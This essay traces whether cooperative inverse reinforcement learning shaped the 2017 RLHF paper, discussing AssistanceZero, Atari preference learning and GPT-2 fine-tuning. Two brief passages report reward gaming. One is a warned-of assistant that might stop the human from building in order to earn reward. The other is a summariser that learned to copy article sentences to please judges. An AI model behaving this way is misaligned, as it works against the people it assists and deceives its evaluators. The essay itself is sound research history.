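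Keeping the modules separate does little harm if the agent asks all its questions first and then works alone, because the theorem about the mean reward applies to the second stage. It does more harm when the agent can still ask questions, or learn by watching the person, while it works.

### An agent that solves an assistance game

In 2017 nobody could have solved a game of this kind for Atari. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work on assistance games used small grids and about ten possible rewards or fewer. Their own game has about $10^{400}$ possible rewards. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of $11\times10\times10$ blocks, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them, and −1 for each wrong one.

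They began by fixing a model of the human and training the assistant with PPO, a successor to the TRPO algorithm the 2017 team used. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions. After several adjustments, the best version built 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

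AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts from what has happened so far which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the Go and chess program AlphaZero does, and trains the network to choose moves that the search found good. In tests with the same human model, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the human model needed 158 actions instead of 200.

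The choice of human model also affected the results. Models that only maximised the reward built faster than real people and predicted them badly, while models that only imitated people built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best assistants came from a human model that combined imitation with search, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared this approach with the way companies train language models. One assistant learned to predict how humans build from 10,000 simulated sessions. Another had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the stage before human feedback in RLHF.

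| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Actions the human model needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Prediction, then imitation | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The results with real people were similar. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero made a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. The 2017 agent could not have learned from such a correction, because people could give it feedback only through comparisons.

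These results do not show that assistance games beat RLHF, since Laidlaw's team did not test a full RLHF system. They give two reasons for leaving it out. First, RLHF usually assumes a single agent, but here a human is acting in the same world. Second, people compare single replies when RLHF is used on language models. The equivalent here would be comparing single moves, and nobody can say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The second reason is fair for RLHF as used on language models, but it doesn't apply to the 2017 method, which compared clips because single moments give people so little to judge by. A version that compared a few seconds of assisted building might have been a stronger baseline.

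The comparison with imitation was also uneven. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions with an expert to copy, while AssistanceZero trained with a model of a human and had the correct score throughout. That score was easy to compute because the goal was a list of blocks. The 2017 team wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write such a score. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model judge whether the task was completed. Someone would then have to make sure that the judge uses the right criteria, and people's comparisons are one obvious way to do that.

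AssistanceZero doesn't solve a full CIRL game either. It searches for the best response to a fixed model of the human and doesn't work out how the human should teach. Theoretical progress has also been slow. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues claim in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* to present the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

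### What "specific instance" can mean

The 2017 paper's phrase is true of the problem it addresses, which is a CIRL game under the assumptions above. A person has a goal that the agent doesn't know, both do well if the agent achieves it, and the person can communicate only by comparing clips.

The algorithm is not a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it isn't even the best response to its own model of the judge. The 2017 agent keeps receiving answers while it learns, but it never plans for them. Inverse reinforcement learning has a better claim to be a case of the cooperative version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a person gives expert demonstrations and then leaves, a robot can do no better than to infer the reward and maximise its mean.

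The description is also broad enough to fit methods that predate CIRL. TAMER fits if the human's only moves are pressing two keys, one for praise and one for criticism, and Wilson's method fits if $\theta$ is the target policy that the person has in mind.

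## Did assistance games influence the work?

Christiano and colleagues worked on a problem that fits the definition of a CIRL game, but their algorithm doesn't solve the game. This leaves open whether CIRL had any effect on what they did. Someone who claims that it did could mean any of these things:

- CIRL gave the team its method.
- CIRL gave the team a way to describe a method that came from elsewhere.
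- Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's four authors, had warned about machines with badly stated goals, and his warnings were part of the reason for the work.

Russell's warnings could have influenced the paper even if CIRL didn't, because a researcher can share his worry and still think a two-player game is the wrong way to address it.

### Who connects CIRL with the 2017 paper?

The authors wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL, which describes the work but doesn't say where the method came from. An account of the project would be the place to explain that, but OpenAI's announcement of June 2017 and Christiano's two accounts from 2023 don't mention CIRL.

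The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses both pieces of research in its section on learning from a human teacher. It first describes CIRL, then credits Christiano and colleagues with showing that a separate reward model greatly reduces the feedback an agent needs. It does not claim that the 2017 method was an application of CIRL, though a hurried reader might conclude that it was.

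The textbook also helps to date the 2017 paper's remark about CIRL. The two texts share a 24-word passage that describes CIRL as "a two-player game between a human and a robot interacting with an environment". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use different wording in their own abstract, so the textbook's sentence most likely came from the 2017 paper. The arXiv text with the CIRL paragraph is dated February 2023, which left some doubt about when the authors wrote it. But the textbook appeared in November 2018, so the paragraph was almost certainly in circulation by then. It is hard to believe that someone revising the paper in 2023 instead copied the sentence from a textbook.

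Later histories give CIRL little or no role. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2025) short chapter on the history of the field runs from TAMER and COACH through the 2017 paper to work on language models, without mentioning CIRL. Lambert warns that the chapter is not comprehensive and concentrates on what led to ChatGPT. He also places COACH at about the same time as TAMER or soon after, although nine years separate them. The omission of CIRL is therefore only weak evidence that it did not influence the 2017 paper.

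Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, but they must have been aware of assistance games, because their survey lists Shah's paper on the benefits of assistance.

### What the Berkeley connections can prove

The people behind the two papers had plenty of chances to exchange ideas. Four researchers in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science wrote the CIRL paper. When it came out in June 2016, Christiano was a doctoral student at the same university.

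*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and Amodei wrote with others, appeared in the same month and mentions CIRL. Two of the 2017 paper's six authors therefore knew about CIRL almost as soon as it was public, roughly a year before the preprint. This is better evidence of possible influence than the citation in the 2017 paper, because it shows that they knew about CIRL before the experiments began.

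But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't mention CIRL in its discussion of scarce human feedback, the problem the 2017 team went on to study. If Amodei and Christiano had seen CIRL as a source of methods for that problem, that discussion would have been the natural place to mention it.

Pieter Abbeel, another of CIRL's authors, could have brought its ideas to OpenAI in person. He was an adviser to the company when it was founded in December 2015, and he worked there during 2016 and 2017, overlapping with Christiano. He may well have talked to the people working on the project, but the overlap doesn't show what they discussed. Abbeel also co-wrote the papers on TRPO and guided cost learning, and his advice on either subject would have been at least as useful to the team as advice about a cooperative game.

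The same doubt applies to Christiano's time at Berkeley. His doctoral research was in theoretical computer science, not robotics, and hundreds of people study in a large department without taking up each other's research. If he did talk to the CIRL authors, he could also have influenced them. By the time their paper appeared, he had spent a year and a half writing publicly about machines that defer to a person's judgement.

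### Russell's warning

The 2017 paper's introduction contains evidence that Russell influenced the motive for the work. Christiano and colleagues cite his *Scientific American* article when they raise the problem of misalignment, and in the next sentence they write that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. They present their method as a partial answer to a worry that Russell had helped to spread.

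The two papers also share vocabulary, but many people who worried about advanced AI used similar language by 2017, so the overlap isn't specific evidence of CIRL's influence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their abstract by saying that a helpful autonomous system must "align its values with those of the humans in its environment". The 2017 paper's introduction refers to misalignment between "our values" and the objectives of machines.

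Christiano didn't need Russell's warning to see the problem, which he had discussed in his 2014 essay, and Amodei had a vivid example of his own in the racing boat. But Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and his name may have made the subject easier to raise in a machine learning paper. The citation is good evidence that the authors wanted readers to connect their work with his concern, and weaker evidence that they would have chosen a different project without him.

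Citing a magazine article for a general danger does not mean adopting its author's technical programme. The same sentence cites Bostrom's book, which nobody would consider a source of the algorithm.

### What could CIRL have added?

CIRL cannot be the original source of the method's main parts, because Akrour's and Wilson's papers, Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents and his first post on training with human feedback all came out before CIRL appeared in June 2016.

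CIRL could still have had a smaller influence during the following year, but the design should then contain something found in CIRL and not in the older work. CIRL's most distinctive idea is that the human may choose actions in order to teach the robot, and the 2017 paper's formula for human choices does not account for teaching.

CIRL also implies that a machine should ask a question when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. But Christiano and colleagues credit that ideal to Akrour's work and to the paper by Krueger, Leike and others, and their own system doesn't meet it.

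The remaining possible influence is the idea of a machine that is uncertain about its goal. The 2017 system measured its uncertainty, but the paper compares its way of doing so with Daniel's work, not with CIRL. The idea is older than CIRL in AI safety, too. Leike and several co-authors later credited Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) with the first formal treatment of how to give an agent the goals its user intends, and described CIRL as one of the later refinements.

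Without the CIRL paper, the 2017 paper would have lacked one paragraph and one reference, but its algorithm and experiments could have been the same. The proceedings version is good evidence of this, because it omits the paragraph and still explains the whole method.

### Another team at Berkeley

Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia presented *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after the OpenAI–DeepMind preprint. Their program also learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, and it selected which pairs to show them. Christiano and colleagues don't mention this work in their survey of related research, and because the two papers appeared so close together, neither is likely to have been the source of the other.

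Dragan also co-wrote the CIRL paper, so people at Berkeley may have been discussing comparisons while Christiano was still there. That would support the case for CIRL's influence, but Christiano had his own reasons for preferring comparisons to scores, which he had set out in his posts. Both teams also had the same published research to draw on and wanted to teach machines to do things that people find hard to demonstrate, so they could have arrived at similar methods without any contact.

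The Berkeley paper also makes it harder to treat the use of comparisons as a sign of CIRL's influence. If Dragan and her CIRL co-authors had seen comparisons as part of their framework from the start, they would probably have used them in the 2016 paper's experiments, where the simulated human instead teaches by steering a robot. Dragan turned to comparisons in a separate project with different co-authors.

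Robotics researchers went on developing this approach outside RLHF, as the reference list of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) shows. The list includes the CIRL paper, the 2017 paper and Sadigh's paper, along with a later study of asking comparison questions in batches and one that used people's preferences to adjust the gait of an exoskeleton. It doesn't establish who influenced whom.

### Comparisons and demonstrations together

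The 2017 paper's six authors all wrote about its method again within about two years, in three papers with different teams. If CIRL had shaped the method, one would expect at least some of them to return to CIRL when they explained or extended it.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) is the closest to the 2017 paper. Legg and Amodei were also on the team. An expert first plays each game, and the agent learns to imitate the recordings. People then compare clips of the agent's play, up to 6,800 pairs per game, and the agent trains on the reward learned from these comparisons, as in 2017. The combined method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games.

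Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor" of theirs. They discuss earlier research on human feedback, inverse reinforcement learning and imitation, but they don't cite CIRL. This is a little surprising, because a person who can both demonstrate a goal and answer questions about it is much more like the human in a CIRL game than one who can only answer questions.

One of their results would have given them a good reason to mention assistance games. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents did clearly worse with human answers than with a synthetic judge's. People had tried to steer the agent by preferring clips where it seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. The reward model learned to reward those movements in themselves, and the agent got stuck repeating behaviour that led nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward was also very sensitive to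 mistakes in the answers.

In CIRL terms, a possible explanation is that the people were giving feedback to teach the machine, which interpreted it as a statement of the final goal. Ibarz and colleagues instead cite MacGlashan's finding that people are bad at shaping rewards, and they use demonstrations to guide exploration more reliably. They treat the people's attempts to teach as a fault in the data, whereas a researcher thinking in terms of CIRL would probably have looked for a learner that could recognise teaching.

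They also stopped using disagreement among reward models to choose questions, because it slowed training and did no better than picking clips at random. This change moved the method further from a game in which the machine asks the questions whose answers would help it most.

### CIRL as an alternative

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from November 2018, devotes most of a page to CIRL. Leike, Martic and Legg, who made up half the 2017 team, wrote it with Krueger and others. Their research plan for making agents act as their users intend builds on the two steps of the 2017 method, which they call reward modelling.

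They list CIRL among the alternatives to their plan, but they also call it a "formal model of reward modeling". These descriptions are compatible if we separate the problem CIRL defines from the ways to solve it. In that problem, a user has a goal and an agent has to find out what it is. The agent can do this through reward modeling or by solving the full game.

Leike and colleagues had two objections to solving the full game. The agent has to start with a prior over reward functions, so the designer has to write down a good prior instead of the right reward function. And if the prior gives the user's real goal zero probability, no amount of feedback will change that.

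They also object that a perfect solution requires too much of the user. Suppose there are 20 possible reward functions and the user can press only "left" or "right". Five presses are enough to encode a number from 1 to 20, which tells the agent which function is correct. But a user who knew the right number could have given it to the programmer. In reality, people aren't fully aware of what they want, and may find it easier to show it through their choices.

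This is a strong objection to CIRL as a method for building agents but a weaker one to CIRL as a description, because a person's choices can depend on what she wants even if she couldn't express it in numbers.

Leike and colleagues then write that CIRL contains two insights that "also motivate our research direction", and this is the passage that most supports an influence. The first insight is that an agent pursuing a hidden reward function can behave well even where nobody is there to give feedback. The second is that a central difficulty of alignment is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want.

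Here three of the 2017 authors say that ideas found in CIRL are among their reasons for learning rewards from people. But they wrote this 17 months after the 2017 preprint, to explain a plan for future work. Three of the later paper's authors, including Krueger, had not worked on the 2017 paper, and any of them could have contributed the passage. Neither insight was unique to CIRL. TAMER's reward model kept predicting after its trainer had left, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already treated the efficient use of human judgement as a research problem.

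Leike and colleagues list the kinds of feedback that researchers have studied, citing Fürnkranz, Akrour and Wirth for preferences between trajectories and Hadfield-Menell for explicit objectives written by the user. They evidently knew the Berkeley work well but credited others for preferences.

They also defend the separation between reward model and policy, which supporters of assistance games regard as a weakness. People can test a separate reward model against a user's judgements before trusting it, and they can replace the agent with a more capable one without learning the goal again. In the Atari games, one can plot the learned reward against the real score to see where the two differ. An agent that solved an assistance game with a single policy would have no separate reward model to inspect.

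Leike and colleagues thank 38 people for detailed feedback, including Christiano and Amodei but none of CIRL's authors. Christiano and Amodei therefore probably read a draft that called CIRL an alternative, though that doesn't mean they agreed with all of it.

Leike and Legg worked on both of the November 2018 papers. They left CIRL out of the one about an algorithm and discussed it carefully in the one about the general problem. Its absence from a technical paper therefore shows only that they didn't think they needed it to explain the algorithm, not that they had forgotten or rejected it. This fits the view that CIRL was a way of framing the work rather than its method.

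### From games to language

Christiano, Brown and Amodei took part in the next important step, applying the method to written text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They write that they follow the 2017 paper in asking people to pick the best of several outputs. They showed four outputs at a time so that people had to read the original text only once.

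If $x$ is the text that a person reads first and $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the four outputs, the predicted probability that the person picks output $b$ is

$$P(b\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model. If the four outputs have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, people should pick the best one about 61 per cent of the time. With two outputs, this is the 2017 choice formula applied to a single reward for each output.

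After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 86 per cent of comparisons. The summaries came from training on 60,000 choices and were less impressive, because the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The people judging the summaries may have relied on copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Ziegler and colleagues cite nothing by Hadfield-Menell. They explain the work's relevance to safety by referring to iterated amplification, debate (in which two AI systems argue before a human judge) and recursive reward modelling from Leike's research plan, in which trained agents help people evaluate the next agents. Christiano, Brown and Amodei thus had a clear occasion to place human feedback in a larger theory of safety, and they and their co-authors chose theories other than assistance games.

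Applying the method to language models also took it further from a cooperative game. In a CIRL game, a human and a robot act in the same world and respond to each other over many steps. In the usual form of RLHF for language models, as Lambert explains, the model receives a prompt and produces one complete answer, which doesn't determine the next prompt. The person's only role in this process is to judge the answer.

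Ziegler and colleagues even recommended less interaction during training. Collecting new human choices as the model trained had helped with summaries, and on one set of forum posts people preferred the model trained this way 71 per cent of the time. But it made little difference on the style tasks, and a system that collected choices continuously was hard to build, debug and check for careless answers. They planned instead to fit a reward model to one batch of choices, freeze it while the language model trained, and then collect more. This is a sensible way to organise a large experiment, but it leaves less of the back-and-forth between person and machine that CIRL was designed to study.

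Christiano, Brown and Amodei didn't mention CIRL when they extended the method to language, and Leike, Martic and Legg treated CIRL as an alternative. Both facts count against the claim that CIRL was the source of the method. They can't prove what the researchers were thinking in early 2017, because people can drop an idea that once mattered to them.

### Could the influence have come through conversation?

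CIRL could still have influenced the paper through conversation, since researchers learn a great deal by talking and seldom cite conversations. Given the connections to Berkeley, it would be strange if nobody had ever discussed CIRL with Christiano or Amodei.

This is a fair reply, and it weakens any argument based only on missing citations. It is a weaker answer to the evidence from the algorithm's design. If a conversation had shaped the algorithm, some part of it should show that influence, but each part has an earlier source that fits better. A conversation could more easily have changed how the authors thought about the problem, for example by encouraging them to see feedback as a way for people to communicate a goal. That would be a real influence, but hard to distinguish from what Christiano already believed.

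Design notes or messages from the months before June 2017 could make the case for influence much stronger if they described the person as a player in a game or discussed how an agent should plan its questions. An abandoned version of the algorithm in which the agent itself decided when to ask would be even stronger evidence, because nobody could dismiss it as a description added afterwards.

A statement from one of the six authors would also help if it named a specific decision that changed after a discussion of CIRL. Christiano has given that kind of detail about Amodei, who he says persuaded him to use real people from the start. A similar recollection from Russell or Hadfield-Menell would deserve attention, but it would need support from someone on the 2017 team or from a document of the time, because they would be claiming partial credit for a method that had since become famous.
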